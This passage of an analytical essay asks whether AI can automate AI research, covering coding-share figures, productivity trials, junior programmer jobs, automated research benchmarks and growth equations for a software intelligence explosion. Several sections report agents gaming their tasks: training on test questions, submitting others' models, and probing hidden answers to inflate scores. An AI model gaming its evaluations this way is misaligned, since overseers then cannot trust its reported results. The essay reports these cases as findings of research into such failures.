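A more widely quoted figure is the share of new code that AI writes. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, put the company's share at more than a quarter in October 2024 and 75% in April 2026, and said engineers approve this code. In 2024, Google researchers described one way of calculating the share. They divided the number of characters programmers accepted from AI suggestions by the total of those and the characters typed by hand, leaving out pasted text. With that method, a tool that finishes a line the programmer already had in mind gets credit for most of the line.

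Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its main programs in May 2026, compared with a few percent before February 2025. Both companies did their own counting and sell coding tools.

Outsiders get lower figures, partly because they can't see inside the companies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) searched for signs of AI in pull requests to public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. By the end of the period studied, 17% of pull requests contained such signs. This is a minimum, since developers can use AI without leaving a trace. For *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise AI-written functions, the small units from which programs are built. They estimated that AI wrote about 30% of the Python functions that American developers published on GitHub,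 the main site for sharing code, at the end of 2024.

These shares don't measure how much of a programmer's work AI has taken over, since people may still take part in every task. To find out whether AI saves time, researchers have to look at what developers get done.

### Whether developers get more done

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for years. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, but tasks took them 19% longer when they could use it. Afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. The result is weak evidence about current tools, because the models they used had time horizons of an hour or less. But it is a good reason to distrust surveys in which programmers estimate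 their own gains.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) includes a follow-up trial with newer tools. Developers from the first trial seemed to need 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, though neither result ruled out zero effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks they would least like to do without AI. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks for which AI helped most, a problem that grows as the tools improve and fewer developers agree to work without them.

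Other researchers have observed developers at work rather than assigning some to go without AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. Its main estimate is that they produced 2.09 times as many pull requests. Total volume rose further, to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, and AI came to write about 90% of the pull requests.

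The number of developers who reviewed these changes grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. The company mostly dealt with this by having people review less. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. AI-written changes were just as likely to be accepted as others, but they were larger and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. There was no comparison company, so some of the increase could have other causes. Developers can also easily open more pull requests when management is counting them.

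Review of public AI code has changed in a similar way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that people other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI, and typically 8 percentage points fewer of those with such signs. The difference disappeared when the calculation weighted contributors suitably, so it may reflect which developers use AI. The review rate for developers who run fleets of agents was below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

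*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), the largest of these studies, followed code all the way to users. It used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, including when they used AI tools, and compared changes in activity between developers who took up a tool and similar developers. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with agents that work in conversation with the programmer and 180% with agents that work on their own.

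Much less of this extra output reached users. According to MIT Sloan's account of the study, the developers started or worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the researchers found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total app use.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. Before a program reaches its users, somebody has to decide what it should do, check that it works, fit it together with other software, and persuade people to try it. AI helps less with these steps. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other.

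A simple calculation shows how strong this effect is. Suppose that finished software *Y* depends equally on coding *C* and other human effort *H*, with that elasticity:

*Y* = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If every quantity starts at 1 and coding rises by 180%, to 2.8, while human effort stays the same, finished software rises by only 24%. Even unlimited coding would raise it by no more than 26%. The equal weights are assumed, not estimated by the study, but they give a result close to the 30% increase in releases. In this model, a better coding agent adds almost no more finished software until AI also does some of the work in *H*.

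There are less pessimistic explanations. Software is released months after the code is written, so some of the extra code may not have been released yet. Some code is useful without being released, such as a script for analysing one set of data. Most code in AI research is like this, because it runs experiments and never becomes a product. The lack of growth in app usage is even weaker evidence about programming ability, because people have limited time for apps, however many new ones there are.

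### Programmers' jobs

If machines could already do everything programmers do, companies would have a strong reason to stop paying programmers. The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which handles payroll for millions of American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used its records up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses across the economy.

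Young people in the occupations most exposed to AI were an exception. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in these occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in less exposed ones. Part of that gap may come from growth in the less exposed occupations rather than a fall in the most exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. According to the first version of the study, from August 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025.

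One would expect this pattern if AI competed mainly with beginners. A new programmer typically gets small, clearly described tasks and doesn't yet know the company's code. METR's test tasks are generally also small and clearly described, and don't require knowing a company's code. An older colleague knows why the code is the way it is and what the customers will complain about.

But interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back. When a company stops hiring, young people are usually affected first, because they are looking for their first job. Critics objected as soon as the study appeared, despite its attempt to account for other economic shocks (Fortune, 2026).

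Remote work is another possible cause. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI, including programming, are also easy to do from home, and beginners may learn less away from their colleagues. The economists Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais found that software engineers who sat near their teammates received more comments on their code, especially the less experienced ones. Employers with remote teams may therefore prefer people who need little training. The timing fits this explanation poorly, since remote work spread in 2020 but the gap opened after late 2022. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson et al., 2026) found that the gap was still widening in 2026. Remote work could still account for some of it if employers were slow to change whom they hired.

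Annual growth in the employment of American programmers of all ages has so far been about 3 percent lower than before ChatGPT, after allowing for changes that affected whole industries. Part of the slowdown could still have causes other than AI.

As with compilers, employment would not necessarily fall even if AI did much more of the work. Companies with access to these tools still pay for experienced programmers, which is stronger evidence against full replacement. They could spend the same money on more AI, but most have apparently decided that the work goes better with the programmers. Some may be cautious or slow to reorganise, so this is better evidence of what employers believe about the tools than of what the tools can do.

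## What AI research needs besides code

The second premise is that a machine that can replace programmers can also do AI research. A researcher at an AI company told Field and colleagues that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D" (machine learning research and development). That would be true only if the work besides coding is a small part of research, or if a good programming system can already do that work or soon learn it.

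### The steps of a research project

A typical project in AI research goes through six steps, usually many times over:

| Step | What it involves | Is it programming? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Deciding what is worth finding out | No |
| Designing an experiment | Choosing models and data, and deciding what result would count against the idea | Very little |
| Writing the code | Changing the training program, building the tests | Yes |
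| Running it | Fitting the runs onto scarce chips, restarting those that crash | Partly |
| Reading the result | Telling a real gain from luck or a fault in the code | Partly |
| Deciding what to do next | Repeating, enlarging or abandoning the experiment | No |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* draws a similar line between engineering, which covers code, infrastructure and looking after training runs, and research, which covers choosing experiments, interpreting them and picking the next idea. The two sometimes overlap. After a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tried one setting after another and found the one causing the crashes in about two hours, instead of the usual two or three days. Finding a fault this way is a small experiment, so a system that does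 it well already has some of the skill needed to interpret results. But Claude didn't have to decide whether the problem was worth solving, and it could easily tell when it had succeeded.

### How much faster coding helps

The formula for a gradual handover assumed that AI does its share of the work in almost no time. If coding is a share *p* of the work and becomes only *k* times as fast, the whole goes

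1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If coding is half the work and becomes eight times as fast, the result is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/8), or about 1.8. The table gives the speed-up of the whole for larger shares, and for coding that takes no time at all:

| Coding's share of the work | Coding 8 times as fast | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
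| 75% | 2.9 | 4 |
| 90% | 4.7 | 10 |

In the first row, coding takes up only 11% of the time remaining after the eightfold gain, so even a perfect coder would add little. If AI also doubled the speed of the other half of the work, the whole would go 3.2 times as fast as at the start. At that stage, a modest improvement in the other steps would help more than any further improvement in coding.

Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The formula requires the speed of coding, so we can't simply use this 8, which measures the amount of code. The two can differ a lot, because people change how they spend their time when code takes less effort to write.

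The eightfold figure doesn't fit Amdahl's law if coding was half the work. The law assumes that each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of everything else. On that assumption, engineers who gave all their time to the other half could at most double their research, and they would need only twice as much code, not eight times as much.

One explanation is that extra code can partly make up for other work, as when someone runs ten rough experiments instead of thinking hard about one. In a simple model, research output is the geometric mean of code *C* and other work *H*, √(*C* × *H*). Engineers then still do best to split their time evenly between the two, so eight times the code gives √8, or 2.8, times the research. If code could replace the other work completely, engineers would spend all their time coding, twice as much as before. Coding four times as fast would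 then produce eight times the code, and research would go four times as fast.

Demirer and colleagues estimated a lower elasticity of substitution, 0.25, between AI and human effort in software that reaches users. Assuming that elasticity, and that coding again starts as half the work, engineers would choose to write eight times as much code only if coding became about 270 times as fast. Coding would then take up 1.5% of their time, and research would go about 2.5 times as fast. These figures are hard to believe, so either code replaces other work more easily at Anthropic or much of the new code adds little.

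Much of this code probably adds little. AI may use more lines than a person would for the same function. Anthropic's staff also use Claude for work nobody would have done before, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup. And people may spend more time producing code than is best for their research, because they enjoy it or because colleagues do. If the same function now takes twice as many lines, and half the remaining code is barely useful, the eightfold increase falls to twofold. The geometric mean then gives a gain of 1.4. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

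All these results concern the work of people. The company as a whole would gain less if its experiments have to wait for compute.

### Research with a score to beat

The simplest way to test AI on the other steps is to set a goal that a computer can score and leave the method to the AI. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible without changing what it does. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting program is, so real training runs would speed up by much less than 52 times. But Mythos Preview is clearly better than a person at this kind of trial and error.

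*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tested agents on a broader task. Agents were given a small language model that had learned only to continue text, one benchmark on which to improve its score, and ten hours on a single AI chip. They had to find data, choose a training method and write all the code. Across four models and seven benchmarks, the best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, raised the weighted average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The makers' own instruction-trained versions of the same models scored 51.1%.

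Much of the gain to 23.2% may have come from learning the expected form of an answer, since the untrained models scored 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples. However, agents beat the official versions on some narrow goals. One trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions, against 67% for Google's own version, but Google had wanted a model that was good at many things, while the agent only had to improve one score.

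The agents could recover from their mistakes. In one case, an agent began training on about 203,000 examples and had finished only 38% of the training when it hit a time limit after nearly six hours. It then cut the data to 20,000 examples, repaired a missing file and ended with a model that solved 37% of a set of programming problems, up from none. A researcher would probably have estimated the running time first. Some agents also cheated, for example by training on the test questions or submitting a model that someone else had trained.

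Anthropic went further in April 2026 with weak-to-strong supervision, an open problem in AI safety. A weak model labels the examples that a stronger model learns from, and the problem is to keep the stronger model from learning the weak one's mistakes. The score is 0 if the stronger model ends up no better than the weak one and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first spent a week tuning four earlier methods by hand and reached a best score of 0.23. They then set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the problem in parallel, with a forum for sharing results. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, or 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

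The agents proposed their own ideas and designed their own experiments, so they were doing much more than programming. But people had chosen the problem, built the scoring system and given each agent a vague starting direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these directions, all the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers.

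The results carried over only partly to other problems. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which was still twice the human result. The second-best method worked on mathematics but made programming results worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They tested only one idea at that scale, in a simple way, so this is weak evidence that such methods fail on large models. But a company wants methods that work on its own large models, and so far none of these has.

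Some agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematical question was usually right, and told the strong model to choose that answer and ignore its teacher. Others worked out the hidden correct answer by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues disqualified these entries, but they had not predicted any of the tricks.

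In August, a larger study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to train small models out of ten bad habits, including flattery, deception and giving in to users who try to get round their safety training. For each habit, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. They also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

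Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had published on at least one of these habits. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. People submitted ideas for seven of the ten habits, and for all seven the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each habit and the comparison used the best one. With that many noisy scores, the highest is probably partly luck. Anthropic's own summary gives figures for deception that are even harder to compare, because they set the agents' best methods, which closed 85% of the gap on average, against the average human idea, which closed 20%.

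Chen and colleagues also compared 30 new runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference. When a trial takes half an hour and a computer scores it, an expert's sense of where to start seems to help very little, because the agents soon find out for themselves what works.

The study also included a small case of AI working on its own successor. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version closed 65% of the safety gap, against 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full safety training. But Claude Sonnet 5 had been working to improve the same score used for this comparison, and that score covers only ten kinds of bad behaviour, while Anthropic's normal training has to deal with many more.

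### Research without a score

Most research questions don't come with a score, so one way to judge AI on them is to submit its papers to a conference. The company Sakana did this with its AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas, runs the experiments and writes the paper. In 2025, reviewers at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference received three of the system's papers without knowing which submissions came from an AI. One paper scored high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calls this an early proof of concept.

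Acceptance proves little, partly because review is unreliable. NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, has twice had two committees judge the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the ones that get in.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other looked for a way to detect when new data in a table no longer resembles the data a model knows. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for using the model, chips for experiments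 and full access to the internet. The researchers who had written the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as they would any conference submission, because they knew the question better than any other reviewer could.

Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They had run hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing and written complete papers. The only technical help they needed was for a fault in the software they ran on. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

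The agents' first hypotheses were close to those the human authors had started with, but the agents dropped them after small tests that could not have shown whether they were right. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for using the model. The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would, which one reviewer called "a huge leap".

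Reviews by other AI systems did not fix the papers. The agents' own reviewer, a separate copy that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections human experts later made, including the most serious, but listed them beside trivial complaints. The agents mostly responded by weakening their claims and adding caveats. The one working on personas also ran stronger experiments that its reviewer demanded, but neither agent fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours. Such a reviewer could perhaps help train better researchers, but it saw only bad papers, so nobody knows whether it would recognise a good one.

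The human reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so these problems probably aren't specific to one model or its tools.

Chen et al. and Kirgis et al. both used Claude Opus 4.8. The model did better than the untested ideas of experienced researchers when it had a score and half-hour trials, but without them it could not produce an acceptable paper in six days. The set-ups also differed in other ways, such as the number of agents, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the score and short trials. Still, the model could program equally well in both, so programming ability was clearly not enough for research without a score.

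### What the companies report

Tests use a few chosen problems, whereas the companies can measure what AI does across all their research. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic says Claude "leads" this share of the work, but at this level, called AL4, a person still sets the goal and supervises. The tasks were also rated by Anthropic's own models, which may overrate work like their own, and outsiders can't check the ratings.

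Even at face value, 26% is far from replacing researchers. If it were a share of working time and those tasks now took people no time, the remaining work would limit the overall speedup to 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times. Claude also helps with many of the other tasks, so the speedup could be larger. The speed of the rise is more striking than the level, but the rise may not continue, since a model that has just become reliable enough for a large group of similar tasks could produce a one-time jump.

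In OpenAI's account of its "research intern", more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully still required a person to step in. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Finding out why a model trains badly is partly programming, so even the more technical steps of research are not yet fully automated.

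### Whether machines can learn research judgment

The skill these agents lacked is largely what researchers call taste. Anthropic has tried to measure one part of it, choosing the next step. It found 129 moments in its researchers' sessions with Claude when the researcher took a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

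Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher chose badly, so these percentages don't mean that the models had better judgment than the researchers. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was a good one, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is better evidence, since they all faced the same moments. It suggests that the models' judgment about the next step is improving along with their other skills, if Claude is a fair judge of it.

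People who expect models to learn the other skills AI research needs can point to programming, which models became good at by training on tasks with automatic checks. Chan and colleagues argue that AI research suits this method unusually well, because an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improves. In biology it might have to wait months for a noisy experiment. Anthropic thinks models may learn taste as they learned to explain jokes, which they could not do at first.

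Wen and colleagues doubt that taste is always needed. If it means only choosing directions that turn out well, trying many different directions may work just as well. Their agents succeeded in several directions the researchers had expected to fail. But this approach needs trials that take little time and compute. In the August study, 150 half-hour trials took about 75 hours on one chip. Chan and colleagues say a full training run can take three months or more, so a company can try only a few ideas at that size. It has to choose them based on results from small models, and some methods that work on small models fail on larger ones.

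The opposing view is that judgment will stay with people longest because the feedback on it is poor. Bad code fails within seconds, but researchers may need months to discover that they chose a bad question, and even then nobody knows what a better one would have led to. AI can also exploit any score that stands in for the real goal, as the weak-to-strong agents did. Anthropic admits that more compute and data might not produce judgment, in which case progress would need a new idea about how to build AI.

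Anthropic argues that AI research would keep accelerating even then. It suggests that setting directions is less than a tenth of the work, so people could do only that and leave the rest to Claude. By Amdahl's law, research could then go more than ten times as fast, if nothing else slowed it down. This assumes that people can separate judgment from the rest of the work. In the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, people had already chosen the question, and the agents still failed because of smaller decisions along the way, such as which data to use and when to abandon an approach. If research needs that kind of judgment every few hours, people must either stay closely involved or accept much worse research.

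How much this matters depends on what kind of research AI companies mostly do, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. According to Anthropic, big ideas such as the transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart. In between, most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If that is right, agents that can't write an acceptable conference paper could still do most of the work that makes the next model better.

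## When automated research speeds itself up

If AI took over all the research at an AI company, the company's software would probably improve faster. The third premise also requires that progress keep getting faster. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who find the next improvement sooner. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the next one takes more work. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger. Most models of this question start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe human research.

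### The growth equation

Let *A* be software efficiency, the amount of useful work a company gets from a fixed amount of compute, and let *L* be the amount of research labour. Then

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The constant *c* only sets the units. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is ½, progress is only 1.4 times as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and the team stays the same, the growth rate of efficiency halves every time efficiency doubles.

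With human researchers, growth stays steady only if the company hires fast enough for *L*^λ to keep up with *A*^β. Efficiency then doubles λ/β times each time research effort doubles. This ratio is the return to research effort, *r*. For example, if research effort doubled every 12 months and efficiency every 8 months, *r* would be 1.5.

With full automation, the company no longer has to hire. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *L* gives

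growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(λ − β)

If *r* is below 1, then λ is smaller than β and growth slows as the software improves. If *r* is exactly 1, efficiency doubles at equal intervals. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

The link between *L* and *A* is clearest when progress makes AI researchers cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues also apply it to progress that makes AI researchers more capable, though they call this assumption potentially questionable. Perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can replace an outstanding one, in which case more capable systems would add more to research than the equation implies.

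### Two examples and an infinity

Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling after full automation takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. This factor is 0.79 when *r* = 1.5 (β = ⅔) and 1.35 when *r* = 0.7 (β = 1.43).

| | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 8.1 months | 6 months | 4.8 months |
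| Third | 10.9 months | 6 months | 3.8 months |
| Fourth | 14.6 months | 6 months | 3.0 months |
| Ten doublings in all | almost 27 years | 5 years | 26 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, so a modest difference in *r* determines whether that gain takes two years or a generation. With *r* = 1.5, the total time never exceeds about 29 months, however many doublings one includes, for the same reason that Chalmers's series 2 + 1 + ½ + … never exceeds four years. In the equation, efficiency therefore becomes infinite after about 29 months.

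That can't happen in reality. The thirtieth doubling would have to take about five hours, and by then software would be a billion times as efficient as at the start. The equation leaves out the time it takes to run an experiment, and it keeps λ and β constant. As Chan and colleagues point out, researchers have to solve some problems in sequence, chips can only run so fast, and *r* must fall below 1 as software approaches its physical limits. Economists have tested such equations only on growth of a few percent a year.

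The equation can still be roughly right about the early doublings. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) compares it to exponential growth, which often describes the start of a process well even though the process later levels off. How useful the equation is depends on how much software can improve before *r* drops below 1, which nobody knows.

The value of *r* determines whether progress keeps accelerating, but not how fast it is at the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. Current models use about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. If expert-level AI needed no more compute to run, OpenAI could therefore do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. AI companies now employ thousands. If the workforce grew a thousandfold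 and λ were ½, software would immediately start improving about 32 times as fast, unless a shortage of compute for experiments prevented it. Even with *r* below 1, a speedup that large could produce years of progress in months before it faded.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson focused on *r* and concluded that software progress could plausibly keep accelerating even if hardware stayed the same. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden modelled how far such an acceleration would go. Both papers draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge, so neither independently supports the other.

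In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill give central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. The 90% intervals, which Chan and colleagues list, are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last rules out a value of 1 or less.

Even these intervals may be too narrow, because they are valid only if the method measures the right things. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of people who had published in a field. This leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas the field borrowed, and the estimate is wrong if their number grew at a different rate from the field's own.

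The estimates also come from years in which companies were buying much more compute. Some software improvements, such as the transformer, bring large gains with a lot of training compute but fairly small ones with little. If the extra compute made part of the past progress possible, *r* would be lower for a company whose compute stayed fixed. However, most estimates leave out improvements to the later phases of training and to the tools that models use, which biases *r* downward. Ho and Whitfill warn that the data behind the debate are less reliable than most people realise, and they would like to see experiments.

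Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues get a lower figure from a rougher calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Software efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the inputs to research, which gives a return of 1. The inputs include compute for experiments as well as staff, so adding researchers alone would presumably return less than 1. But the result depends heavily on how fast software has improved. The paper also cites estimates from 2.5 times a year, for the first phase of training on the largest machines, to 10 times a year for the whole process. With the same growth in inputs, the return could be from 0.8 to 2.1.

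### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's results to calculate how soon fully automated research would reach ten times today's pace. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so *r* is about 1.4. Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies the growth rate by 1.31, so the next one takes 76% as long. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes about 4.5 months, as doublings do now, research would reach that pace after about 17 months, and a year's progress at today's speed would then take five weeks.

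The average λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually expect the pace to less than double. The value of λ matters because the speed of the acceleration depends on λ − β as well as their ratio. If we keep the same *r* but set λ to 1, reaching the tenfold pace takes about 23 months. With λ at 1, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates give between 14 months (*r* = 1.9) and about three years (*r* = 1.2).

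The calculation also needs software to become about 370 times as efficient without *r* falling. Cunningham and colleagues say that the compute needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so a 370-fold improvement is not outlandish, though that progress came with an enormous increase in compute. But Chan and colleagues start from today's pace and leave out any jump in pace from millions of new AI researchers, and such a jump would bring the date forward. Their result shows that moderate values of *r* are enough for a dramatic acceleration within a couple of years of full automation, if nothing else gets in the way.

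Davidson and Houlden also allowed for an initial jump and for limits on how efficient software can become. They guess that a software intelligence explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. The first outcome would be a large acceleration, but far slower than the vertical line implied by the equation.

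### When people still do part of the research

So far, AI has been doing all the research. If people still do some of it, better software adds to only part of the research effort. Suppose that research effort is a weighted geometric mean of AI labour and human labour, with weight *s* on the AI:

research effort = (AI labour)^*s* × (human labour)^(1 − *s*)

If the number of people stays the same, progress accelerates when *r* × *s* is greater than 1. The AI's weight, *s*, must therefore be above two thirds if *r* = 1.5, and above 83% if *r* = 1.2. While AI is still taking over tasks, *s* is also rising, which adds to the acceleration.

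Cunningham and colleagues developed a more general version that can use measurements from companies. They multiply three quantities: how much extra research effort improves software, how much better software improves AI's capabilities, and how much more capable AI adds to research effort. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even if staff and compute do not grow. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it does not require full automation.

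They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Given their figures for the first two quantities, the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, the switch alone would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by at least 15%.

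To see how near companies are to this, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Assuming Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them no gain, their productivity rose 9% per point, so the feedback was too weak. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain would mean only 4% per point.

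This conclusion is uncertain. If software improves tenfold a year, the requirement falls from 15% to about 7% per point, and 9% would be enough. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think each point has been adding more recently. Their calculation is fair evidence that feedback was too weak in 2025, but it is of little use for predicting when feedback might become strong enough.

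Another way to get the same answer is to look at a company's budget. If a company spends its money sensibly, the share of its research spending that goes to running AI researchers shows how much they contribute. The paper's figures imply that this share would have to reach about half on a favourable estimate and 100% on an unfavourable one. No company publishes this share. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the part of its research compute used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, but it didn't say how large that part had become.

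Running more AI researchers may also achieve less than the growth equation assumes. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents quickly found cheap improvements but had almost stopped making progress by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain. If this is typical, a million copies of one agent would mostly find the same improvements, and λ would be low until a better agent was developed.

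Acceleration can also end because AI improves only some parts of the process and the other parts limit the gain, as in Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary spurts, probably in work whose results a computer can easily check. They also think AI could rapidly get better at improving algorithms, and perhaps at mathematics and coding generally, without a similar acceleration in most economically useful work.

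### Several loops at once

A feedback loop that is too weak to cause an acceleration by itself can still contribute to one. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek worked out the general conditions for explosive growth in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), which covers research on both software and chips. Better chips let a company run more AI researchers, which can improve the software, and better software makes those researchers more useful for designing chips.

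Suppose, with invented numbers, that making software 1% better raises the amount of software progress per month by 0.8%. Because that is less than 1%, software's growth rate would fall if it depended on software alone. Suppose the figure for chips is 0.7%, so their growth rate would also fall on its own. Now suppose that a 1% improvement in either also raises progress in the other by 0.3%. The two together then accelerate, because the product of these cross-effects (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09) is larger than the product of the amounts by which software and chips each fall short of 1% (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06).

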